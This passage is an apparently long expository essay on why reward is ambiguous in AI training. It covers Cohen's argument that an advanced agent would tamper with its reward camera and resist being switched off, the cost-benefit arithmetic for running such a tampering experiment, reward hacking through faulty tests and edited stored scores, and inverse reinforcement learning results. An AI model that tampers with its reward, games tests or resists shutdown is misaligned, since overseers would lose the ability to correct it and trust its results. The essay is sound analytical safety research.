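6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents if winning is possible. The opponents here are people who need the same resources for other purposes, such as growing food.

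The first four assumptions lead the agent to experiment. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it abandons the distal model, and its best plan is now to control what the camera sees.

The remaining assumptions explain why the agent wouldn't stop at a piece of paper. People would take the paper away or switch the agent off, and an agent that cares about rewards far into the future would want to prevent this. Cohen argues that it would always have a use for more protection, since it would spend resources even to cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. The agent would still have this motive if it changed the memory cell that holds the reward, because people could still shut down the computer.

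If the agent had kept believing the distal model, it would have tried to make the world better, because the box is truthful by assumption. Cohen grants that even then the agent might seek power to make sure everything goes well. The piece of paper matters because it leads the agent to aim at something people don't care about.

The experiment can only count against the distal model. The agent can make the camera's number differ from the box's and see the distal model fail, but every reward it observes has come through the equipment that delivers rewards. Tampering with the wire instead could refute the camera model, but only in favour of a model even closer to the agent's own computation. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent may decide people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this.

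In the interview, Cohen was asked where the reward really comes from. He answered that if the agent never interrupts the channel, we should call the two models equally correct. On his account, then, even a better learner couldn't find the right answer in the ordinary training data, because the data don't contain one. Separating the models would first require an intervention that makes their predictions differ.

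### How one episode can outweigh a million

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already sketched the argument with an operator in Oxford who types rewards at a keyboard. They present this sketch as informal and do not claim to have settled the matter. The same paper gives the rule by which their agent revises its beliefs:

w(ν | history) ∝ w(ν) · ∏ₖ ν(oₖ, rₖ | earlier history, aₖ)

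Here w(ν) is the weight that the agent gives to model ν before it has seen any data. The product multiplies together the probabilities that ν assigned to each observation oₖ and reward rₖ, given the action aₖ and everything before it. To compare the distal and proximal models, we can divide one weight by the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data on the distal model ÷ probability of the data on the proximal model)

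Suppose the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the distal model. In an ordinary episode the box and the camera agree, so both models give the observed reward the same probability. If that probability is 0.99, the odds become 9 × (0.99 ÷ 0.99) = 9. They are still 9 to 1 after a million such episodes. The agent may get much better at predicting reward, but it learns nothing about which model is right.

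Now suppose that a false number appears in front of the camera for one episode. The resulting reward has a probability of 0.01 on the distal model, which allows for some unexplained error, and 0.99 on the proximal model. The odds become

9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 1/11

The proximal model is now eleven times as likely as the distal one, so its probability is 11/12, or about 92%. The same episode leaves the camera model and the wire model tied, because the false number also travelled down the wire.

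A similar calculation shows when the agent would have reason to create such an episode. Suppose that ordinary work gives a reward of 0.6 per episode, and that the test gives no reward but reveals for certain which model is right. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then get a reward of 1 per episode by controlling the camera, a gain of 0.4. With a probability of 0.1 on the proximal model and n episodes to come, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × n = 0.04n. This exceeds the 0.6 the agent gives up during the test when n is greater than 15. With a thousand episodes to come, the expected gain is 40, but with five it is only 0.2, so the agent should keep doing ordinary work.

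This calculation leaves out the agent's risk of getting caught. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that also carry little of this risk. He doubts that the argument works for a less capable agent, because people would shut it down as soon as it did anything that looked bad.

### What a faulty test reveals

Unlike the numbers from the magic box, real rewards contain errors, and these errors can help distinguish some of the readings. Christiano made this point in his exchange with Ngo. Because human evaluations don't perfectly track whether a model did the task, he expected training to include many cases where a model that cares only about the task gets less reward than one that cares about the evaluation.

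In the sorting example, suppose developers train on 1,000 tasks with one test each, and 3% of the tests are faulty. A model that always sorts correctly gets a total reward of 970. A model that always gives the answer that passes the test, even when the test is faulty, gets 1,000. The table compares the rewards predicted by three readings for four kinds of episode.

| Episode | Reward if it tracks correctness | Reward if it tracks the tests | Reward if it tracks the stored score |
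|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, sound test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong program, sound test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong program that matches a faulty test | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong program that changes its stored score to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The faulty tests are evidence against the correctness reading, but they don't distinguish "the tests pass" from "the stored score is 1". Those two readings agree on every training episode, however many tests are faulty, unless a program tampers with its stored score or an accident has the same effect.

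An error that separates two readings in principle may still have no effect on the update. If one of eight attempts reproduces the mistake about Émile, the update favours that attempt, but if all eight sort the names correctly, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the faulty test.

Predictable errors in the tests are the most likely to push a model away from correctness. The misplaced É is predictable because it comes from a common default. A typing mistake in one expected answer isn't predictable, so a model that can't see the tests has little chance of matching it. The total of 1,000 is based on a model that can predict every error.

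Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result also applies here. A model that always sorts correctly averages 0.97, which is 0.03 below the maximum, so a training run that stops within 0.05 of the maximum could end with either model. Christiano is right that grader errors create training pressure against a model whose only goal is the task, but the strength of that pressure depends on how common the errors are and whether the model can predict them.

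The pressure towards tampering is harder to estimate, because it may depend on a few episodes. According to appendices to Cotra's takeover argument, published by Cold Takes, if a model tampers with its reward even once, as an experiment, training immediately reinforces whatever inclinations led it to try. But according to the same appendices, opportunities to tamper may be rare if security is good, and more ordinary ways of getting reward may be consistently easier.

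A policy-gradient update uses only the attempts the model made. If a model would have changed its score but never found a way, the update can't reward it for being willing. Good security therefore prevents the episodes that would reinforce tampering, but it also leaves developers without evidence about what the model would do if it had the chance.

### Policies that don't plan for reward

The box argument concerns an agent that predicts its reward and plans with those predictions. *Reward is not the optimization target* instead discusses model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly and doesn't require it to contain a model of reward. By the essay's definition, an agent is a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In the essay's example, such an agent would rather get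 reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting reward.

The CoinRun agents scored well throughout training, but in the test they ran past the coin, the only thing that earned reward. Their critic, which was trained to predict reward, assigned the highest value to the wall, but the policy it had helped train went straight through the wall. A training system can therefore learn to predict reward without its policy choosing actions that match the prediction.

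A language model in training also lacks the evidence that the box agent uses. The box agent covers the camera, receives a reward and revises its beliefs. The model that writes the sorting program normally doesn't see its score, so if its program changed the stored number, the model would get no evidence within the episode that the trick had worked. The odds calculated above describe the box agent's beliefs, but for the sorting model they describe what an outside observer could infer from the training records.

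Ngo thought this lack of observation would make reward a hard goal to learn, and compared this to people caring about their children more readily than about their genes. Christiano replied that people knew nothing about genes while they were evolving, whereas models will understand reward during training. He added that people also care about what they will leave behind when they die, although they never observe it. Neither offered an experiment that could decide between these intuitions.

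On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen responded to the claim that trained agents needn't pursue reward. He argued that an agent facing a series of new games has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and that the agent can interfere with that observation whether or not we call it reward. For a chat assistant, the observation might be a user saying that an answer is perfect. An assistant that aimed to get such praise could try to get it by any available means.

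This reply works best for signals the model can see. A coding model that can run public tests could edit them and see them pass, which is close to holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. But the reply only gives us a reason to expect capable agents to pursue some signal. It doesn't show that the signal would be the hidden score in the training system.

Cohen also replied that an agent is unlikely to maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. He made an exception for narrow tasks, where a policy might do well without working out its goal as it goes. Christiano took reward-seeking seriously but accepted a related objection, that deliberately optimising reward may not score much better than a collection of learned heuristics, so we can't confidently predict which training will favour. The box argument is therefore much stronger for agents that must discover unfamiliar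 goals during a task than for policies that can succeed through habits learned in training.

### Could the prior settle the matter?

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the learner's initial preferences determine which one it favors. These preferences are the prior in a Bayesian agent and the inductive bias in a neural network, which is the tendency of the network and its training method to find some solutions more easily than others.

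Langosco and colleagues observed such a bias in another maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards fitted both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines", and the bias favoured colour. A bias can therefore determine which goal an agent pursues, but that goal may not be the one the designers intended. The researchers expect agents to learn a wrong goal when it involves simpler features than the intended goal or offers more frequent signs of progress.

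Cohen accepts that a prior could prevent tampering in some cases. In his example of a chess-playing agent, the hypothesis that the agent gets reward for winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that it is on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and issues a reward when it records a win. A rational agent wouldn't test the more complicated hypothesis. But an agent whose work requires a detailed understanding of cameras and computers already has most of what it needs to represent the proximal model, so that model adds little complexity.

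In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen argues that even an agent that finds the intended reading quite a bit more plausible will probably try tampering just in case, provided that the test sacrifices little and the agent has a long future to plan for. In the earlier calculation, if p is the probability of the proximal model and n is the number of episodes to come, the test is worthwhile when 0.4pn is greater than 0.6, or when p is greater than 1.5/n. The agent therefore needs p to be above 10% with 15 episodes to come, but only above one in a million with 1.5 million.

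Developers could try to strengthen the preference by supplying the missing episodes. One of the Hear This Idea hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the developers would need some way to tell it, such as a button they press whenever a reward is false. The training data would then fit a revised proximal model in which reward is the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. This model is slightly more complex than the original, while the distal model stays the same. Cohen thought enough such additions might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and wanted researchers to find out whether the approach is reasonable.

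Simulated episodes have a similar problem. Cohen pointed out that a learning algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on situations that have never happened. Evolution couldn't do this, and he gives that as one reason people don't consistently try to maximise their number of descendants in a world with sperm banks. But to simulate an episode with paper in front of the camera, the algorithm has to give that episode a reward. A simulator built on the distal model would use the number on the box, and one built on the proximal model would use the number on the paper, so the simulated data would repeat the simulator's initial assumption.

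Cohen also doubts that strong biases are compatible with high ability. He describes agents like those in CoinRun as not open-minded enough, since a better agent would try the goal it found most plausible and change course if no reward came. He acknowledges that this may have been impossible in the experiments, because the agents no longer received reward during the test. A deployed language model also receives no reward during most of its work. Without feedback, even an open-minded model has no way to find out which reading was right, but it still has to act on one.

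## How many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

Someone who watches that model act has to work backwards from its behaviour to a reward function, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Developers mostly use this method to learn what people want by watching what they do, but the same mathematics applies to working out what a trained model is pursuing.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An agent behaves optimally in a known environment, and the task is to find every reward function that makes its policy optimal, of which there are always infinitely many.

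### Constant rewards and changes of scale

A policy is optimal if the agent could never do better by choosing a different action once and then returning to the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition as

(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward in each state. Pπ gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy, and Pₐ gives them when it takes action a. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the value of each state, or the return the agent can expect from there. The condition therefore requires the policy's choice to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would.

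If R is 0 everywhere, the left side is 0 for every policy, so the condition always holds. The same is true of any other constant. If an agent gets 5 whatever it does, every action is optimal. Strictly speaking, a model that alphabetises names perfectly might have a constant reward function and just happen to sort them, and no amount of further sorting can rule this out.

Changing the scale makes no difference either. Amin and Singh prove that R and αR + c, for any positive α and any constant c, give the same optimal policies in every environment. They compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Their proof assumes that the agent acts forever. If an agent can end its episode early, adding 1 to every step gives it a reason to keep going, just as subtracting 2 from every score gave Ngo's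 model a reason to stay out of the training data.

### Adding rewards for progress

Designers often add rewards for progress because a single reward at the end gives a learner little to go on, but the added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites the example of an agent that steered a bicycle and earned reward for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward on each approach without finishing.

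Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to bonuses of the wrong form and describe a form that is safe. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the bonuses are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

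The terms in the middle cancel, so after n steps the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so in the long run the bonuses change the return of every path from s₀ by exactly −Φ(s₀). This amount is the same for every policy that starts there, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and let an agent in state s₀ choose between two actions. Action a leads to s₁ and gives a reward of 1, while action b leads to s₂ and gives a reward of 0. The agent then stays in that state forever and receives no more reward. Now suppose s₂ has a potential of 10 and the other states have a potential of 0. Action b now gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, but each later step in s₂ gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. With discounting, those later steps total −(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9, so the return from b is still 0.

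| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Original total | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward for the action itself | 1 | 9 |
| Shaped rewards afterwards | 0 | −9 |
| Shaped total | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped total if b now leads to s₁ | 1 | 9 |

The shaped reward for b is nine times the shaped reward for a, yet the agent still chooses a. This works only if the agent receives the later penalties. If the episode ended on arrival in s₂, the agent would keep the 9, which is why the standard definition sets the potential of terminal states to zero.

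In the last row, someone has changed the environment so that b leads to s₁, but kept the shaped rewards as a table of states and actions. The table still gives 9 for b, and the agent no longer loses reward by staying in s₂, so it switches to b. Under the original rewards it would have kept choosing a. Recomputing the bonus for the new destination would fix this, since b would then earn 0. But an observer who had inferred the shaped table from behaviour wouldn't know that part of the 9 was a bonus.

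*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Unless we know more about the environment, any change to the rewards that isn't of this form or a positive rescaling may make a worse policy optimal.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Observers can also use data other than optimal behaviour, such as scores for whole episodes or people's choices between two clips. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what most of these sources can reveal with unlimited data. It treats each source as a function f of the true reward function. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the source gives the same data for both reward functions, so no learner can use it to tell them apart.

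Besides shaping, they identify two kinds of change that often go undetected. One is to change the rewards of transitions that never occur. The other is to redistribute reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 2 and 2 have the same average as rewards of 4 and 0.

| Data | What remains open |
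|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an expert who makes random errors | Shaping; redistribution among outcomes |
| Exact returns for whole episodes | Shaping with zero potential in starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy choices between whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; unreachable transitions |
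| Noisy choices between fragments of episodes | Impossible transitions only |
| Error-free choices between fragments | Impossible transitions and positive rescaling; in some environments, much more |

It may seem odd that a judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't. The explanation lies in the assumed pattern of mistakes, called Boltzmann noise, in which the judge errs more often when the options are close in value. The frequency of errors then measures the gap. To find the reward r for one step, we can ask the judge to choose between that step and an empty fragment with a return of 0. If the judge picks the step with probability p, then

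r = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

where β measures how reliable the judge is. With β equal to 1, a judge who picks the step 73% of the time reveals a reward of about 1, and one who picks it 88% of the time reveals a reward of about 2.

Even a perfect judge's ranking of outcomes may not determine the best policy. Suppose the judge ranks three outcomes whose true values are 0, 1 and 3. Values of 0, 1 and 1.5 would give the same ranking. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome for certain and a fair coin toss between the best and worst should take the toss under the true values, where it is worth 1.5 on average, and refuse it under the other values, where it is worth 0.75.

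Noise helps only if it has the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the exact pattern of errors and on unlimited data, and note that real demonstrators are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same. A developer who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward function that leads to one, and most of the sources in the table are good enough for that. Changing the environment removes this protection. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability, and each is truly worth 1. Learned rewards of −504 for X and 506 for Y also average 1, so they fit the choices of any expert who cares about expected reward. If the probabilities change to 60% and 40%, the learned reward for the action becomes

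0.6 × (−504) + 0.4 × 506 = −100

although its true reward is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a solution exists for any target number and any change in the probabilities, however small. The proof shows what the data fail to exclude, and a learner that preferred small numbers wouldn't choose −504 and 506. The problem also goes away if rewards can depend only on the state and action, but shaping remains possible in that case, and it was enough to reverse the choice between a and b.

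The rows on unreachable transitions apply to the difference between the distal and proximal readings, because overwriting the stored score is an unreachable transition when training is secure.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

Rerouting action b to s₁ caused trouble for anyone relying on the shaped table, but an observer who watched the agent in both environments could use the change to tell the two tables apart. After the rerouting, an agent with the original table would still choose a, while an agent with the shaped table would choose b.

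Amin and Singh call ambiguity from constant rewards and rescaling "representational" and accept that no experiment can remove it. They call the rest "experimental" because it comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also give a smaller value to a square y and pass through y when this adds no steps. Adding walls distinguishes these cases. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, it values y, and the distances help to show how much.

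They prove that an experimenter who can set up any environment on a given set of states can recover the reward function to any desired precision, apart from its scale, provided that it isn't constant. The method has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in its present state or switch to the partner. Its choices show which state in each pair it prefers. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar contest finds the worst.
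2. In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble between the worst state and the best. The experimenter adjusts the odds, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is almost indifferent. Those odds give the state's value on a scale from worst to best.

A single environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, the two contests take about seven environments each and the gambles take about seven more, for a total of about 21.

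Few experimenters have such complete control. Amin and Singh also simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best single-maze method they tried still had an average error above 5 on its worst square. Help from the person being observed doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this point about an earlier proposal in which a human and a machine act together, because they still act in only one environment.

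All of these experiments rely on the agent choosing optimally. If an agent goes to y because it has misjudged the distance to x, the experimenter will overestimate the value of y.

### Agents that make mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer who knows the whole policy π still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

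Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. The sorting model that puts Émile last is a mild example, since either a false belief about the right order or a wish to pass the faulty test would explain its program. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem in general, because a different planner can account for whatever the agent does in them.

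Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. They then consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- The person values nothing and has a planner that always outputs π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes in each state, and greedily takes the largest immediate reward.
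- The person gets −1 for doing what π prescribes, and always chooses the smallest immediate reward.

The simplest pair that fits the behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. A program can run that planner on that reward function to get the policy π, then build any of the absurd pairs from π with a few more lines of code. The absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude them.

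Behaviour doesn't determine the sign of the reward. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so does the pair (−p, −R), which adds only two minus signs. Here −p is a planner that does for any reward function what p would do for its negative. For example, a chess player who usually wins might want to win and play well, or might want to lose and consistently choose moves that defeat that aim.

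Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, so behaviour alone can't supply all these details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the comparison depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation has the shortest description.

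An assistant that infers a person's reward function only from their behaviour could perform badly by the person's actual reward function. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible return) is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have. The person's behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour with some planner.

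Although many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, combined with data, will be enough to infer a person's goals. One approach they find promising starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

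Another reply is that biases are sensible ways to use limited thinking time, which would restrict the possible planners. They answer that restricting planners this way would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

One can also question how much the absurd pairs matter. If a person's behaviour does come from goals and planning, the shortest program for that behaviour might have to compute those goals. An observer could then look for them inside the program, which would give the observer more information than the policy alone. But the observer would still need some basis for calling one part of the program a goal and another a bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this requires an assumption.

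The result counts most strongly against the idea that a learner could discover people's values from their behaviour without any initial assumptions about human rationality. It counts much less against a learner that starts with reasonable assumptions and corrects them, although errors in those assumptions can lead it to misjudge what people want.

### Ends, means and mistaken beliefs

A common error is to mistake why someone prefers something. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

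In a standard method for learning from human choices, the learner assumes that people compare two clips by the reward collected within each. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone comparing two chess positions prefers the one more likely to lead to a win, even though neither contains a win. Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding V(s), the value of the clip's final state s, to the reward collected in the clip.

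If a person considers future prospects when comparing clips, but the learner assumes they consider only the reward within each clip, the learner can provably end up learning value instead of reward. Suppose every comparison is between single steps that start in the same state and differ only in where they end. The person prefers the step whose ending has better prospects, and the learner attributes this preference to reward. With unlimited data linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

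Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. Their example has three states:

- The common state is worth 0, and the agent has only a small chance ε of leaving it at each step.
- The instrumental state is worth −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal is worth a large reward M, but the agent must then return to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. One trip round the three states takes about 102 steps and earns 99, an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that the instrumental state gets 5 instead of −1. The full trip then appears to earn 105 ÷ 102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true average is −1 per step, the worst possible.

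Shaping with the value function as the potential wouldn't have caused this. In the example with s₂, the agent received a reward of 9 for entering a promising state and then lost 1 for every step it stayed. A reward function that mixes in value rewards the agent for being in a promising state and never subtracts that reward later. Marklund and colleagues report a related finding by Knox and colleagues, who considered rewarding each action by its optimal advantage, the difference between the action's value and the value of the state. This preserves the best policies because an action's optimal advantage is its average shaped reward when Φ is the optimal value function. But agents trained on learned approximations of the advantage did poorly in their experiments.

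Something like the three-state failure has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, where the learned reward was high. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because short periods of resistance are a step towards a cure and a cured patient stops coming. Their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state environment, and they expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too strict for real environments.

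Value also depends on what a person believes, and those beliefs can be false. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a clip of it moving left. A learner that knows the true layout and assumes the person does too can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward on the left.

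Their solution is to estimate the reward function and the person's value function separately. The false belief then appears as a high value at the left edge, and the reward stays with the treasure. They prove that the resulting reward function correctly expresses the person's preferences over complete futures, under two axioms. The first is that some reward function can express those preferences. The second is that the person judges each clip by imagining how it would continue, using one consistent picture of the world. The method therefore allows for false beliefs, but a person whose picture of the world changed from one comparison to the next would violate the second axiom.

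### Designers and observers

The results on comparisons and on confusing means with ends are the most relevant to designers who train reward models on human feedback. Suppose people who rate coding transcripts prefer a model that runs its tests before answering, because they expect this to lead to correct programs. A reward model that gives credit for running tests, rather than for correct programs, could reward a model for running them repeatedly. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the error lies in how the learner interprets each choice. Skalse and colleagues also show that a reward model that works well in training may fail when the same actions begin to have different consequences.

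An observer studying a trained model can run the same weights in many constructed environments, starting afresh each time. This is an advantage over anyone studying people, and it brings the observer closer to the situation in Amin and Singh's work. But the model may choose badly, or may believe it is in a different environment from the one the observer built, and then Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns. The model might also not be pursuing a reward function at all. Inverse methods would still find one, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. They would find one for the CoinRun agents that ran through the wall, and for a sorting model that has only habits.

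## Does the training set-up itself single out one reading?

An observer can't determine which reward function a model pursues from its behaviour alone. But developers also know what they wanted, wrote the code that computes the reward, and can work out what kind of behaviour an update strengthens. Any of these facts might be a reason to call one reading of reward correct.

### What the designers wanted

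The faulty test in the sorting task is a mistake only because the developers wanted the names in the right order. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the gap between a wish and its specification with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. We can call that outcome bad because we know what Midas intended.

A training system has no record of what its designers want, which can affect training only through the tasks and tests they choose. Suppose two teams run the same training code with the same model, tasks, tests and random numbers. One team wants programs that sort names in correct alphabetical order. The other is replacing an old database and wants programs that reproduce its order, which puts É after Z. The test that puts Émile last is an error for the first team and correct for the second. Every reward and every update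 is the same, so the two teams end up with identical models.

Designers may also deliberately reward something other than what they want. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) starts from the view that a reward function is whatever best serves the designer's goal, so a designer can find one by search. The experimenters searched over twelve parameters of a reward modelled on innate drives, then trained agents on the best version. On this view, it would be a mistake to infer the goal from the reward, because the designers chose the reward for its effects. Those effects can also change. When the experimenters added an action, absent during the search, that reset the agent's needs without effort, the agent learned less than one rewarded only for the task.

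### Where does the reward process begin?

Carlsmith defines the specified goal by the training set-up, not by what anyone has in mind. It is whatever the reward process would reward across all circumstances if the process were held fixed and free of tampering. Carlsmith's example is a nearly perfect system of human feedback that rewards a model to the degree that it really is helpful, harmless and honest. The specified goal here is being helpful, harmless and honest, and the reward process is the machinery that assesses these qualities.

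To apply this definition, we must say where the reward process begins. Carlsmith pictures it starting at the sensors or, where nothing counts as a sensor, at some hazy point where evaluation has clearly begun. In the sorting example, much depends on this choice. Suppose the developers generated the expected answers with a default comparison, glanced over them, and missed that Émile came after Zoe in a list of two hundred names. They would have noticed this in a list of five. Suppose also that they revise the tests when users complain.

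If we hold the test file fixed, a program earns a reward of 1 whenever its output matches the answers in that file. The specified goal is then to match those answers, which put Émile last. Names that appear in no test can go anywhere, and a program that prints stored answers achieves the goal as well as one that sorts.

We could instead hold fixed the people who write the tests, including their habits, and let the file vary. The specified goal is then to put any new list in the order these people would write down. They would correct a short list but leave a long one in the default order, so Émile's place now depends on the length of the list.

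We could go back further and hold the users' approval fixed, letting the developers rewrite the tests to follow it. French users want Émile among the other names that start with E. Swedish users want Åsa after Zoe, because Å follows Z in the Swedish alphabet. The goal is now an order the users like, and putting each user's closest friends first might achieve it better than alphabetical order.

We can't choose between these goals by ruling out tampering, because what counts as tampering also depends on where the process begins. If the process includes the test file, a model that edits the file is tampering. If the process begins when the grader reads the file, the edited file is part of the starting conditions, and editing it is an efficient way to get what the process rewards.

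This is why Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify a single privileged specified goal. He also mentions the difficulty of excluding goals that give a model a reason to cooperate with training. A model that aims to gain power later will also earn high reward in many circumstances, so a reliably high score doesn't show that a model has the specified goal.

He keeps the concept because he needs it to describe a model whose goal is the scoring of gold coins rather than the coins themselves. If we always treated reward itself as the specified goal, we couldn't say that the designers had rewarded the right thing and the model had learned a different goal. The concept also becomes fairly definite once someone chooses a boundary. Whether the test writers would correct a list of five names is a question about those people, and answers to it can be wrong.

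### The number in the code

The update for the sorting program uses several numbers: the grader's 1, the advantage of 0.75 and the scaled value of 1.73. Only the scaled value sets the strength of the update. The code has a variable named "reward", but someone who says that the model "really" gets that variable is choosing a number by its name.

Two essays from 2022 reject the assumption that a model wants any of these numbers. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the AI's computations are mostly about rubbish, bins and how to grasp things, so the update strengthens those computations. Later the AI learns that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press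 it again, but nothing in its training has made it care about that. An AI that cares about tidying even has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it might make the AI stop caring about rubbish.

Turner also denies that rewards express how good outcomes are. The progress bonuses described earlier support him. One action earned a reward of 9 although the total return from taking it was 0, and the bonus was there to guide learning.

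The other essay, Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes training from the position of a model imagined to be conscious. The model wakes up with no memories, acts, falls unconscious, and wakes again slightly altered, without ever receiving anything. Ringer therefore recommends restating claims about what models do "to get reward" as claims about selection. For example, people often say that models will learn to deceive their raters to get more reward. This could mean that raters sometimes approve of deceptive answers, so training makes such answers more common, whether or not the model has a goal. Or it could mean that training gives the model an internal goal closely tied to approval, and that the model deceives people to achieve it. The second claim needs an argument that training produces such goals.

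Both essays are right that the update rule doesn't determine what goal a model learns. Ringer goes further and says that any goal a model learns will be something other than getting more reward, because the model never sees the reward. That doesn't follow for a language model, which can read about reward before it is trained with rewards. Turner acknowledged in a note added in 2025 that he hadn't understood in 2022 that pretraining could give a model thoughts about reward early on, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. He thinks experiments are needed to settle the question.

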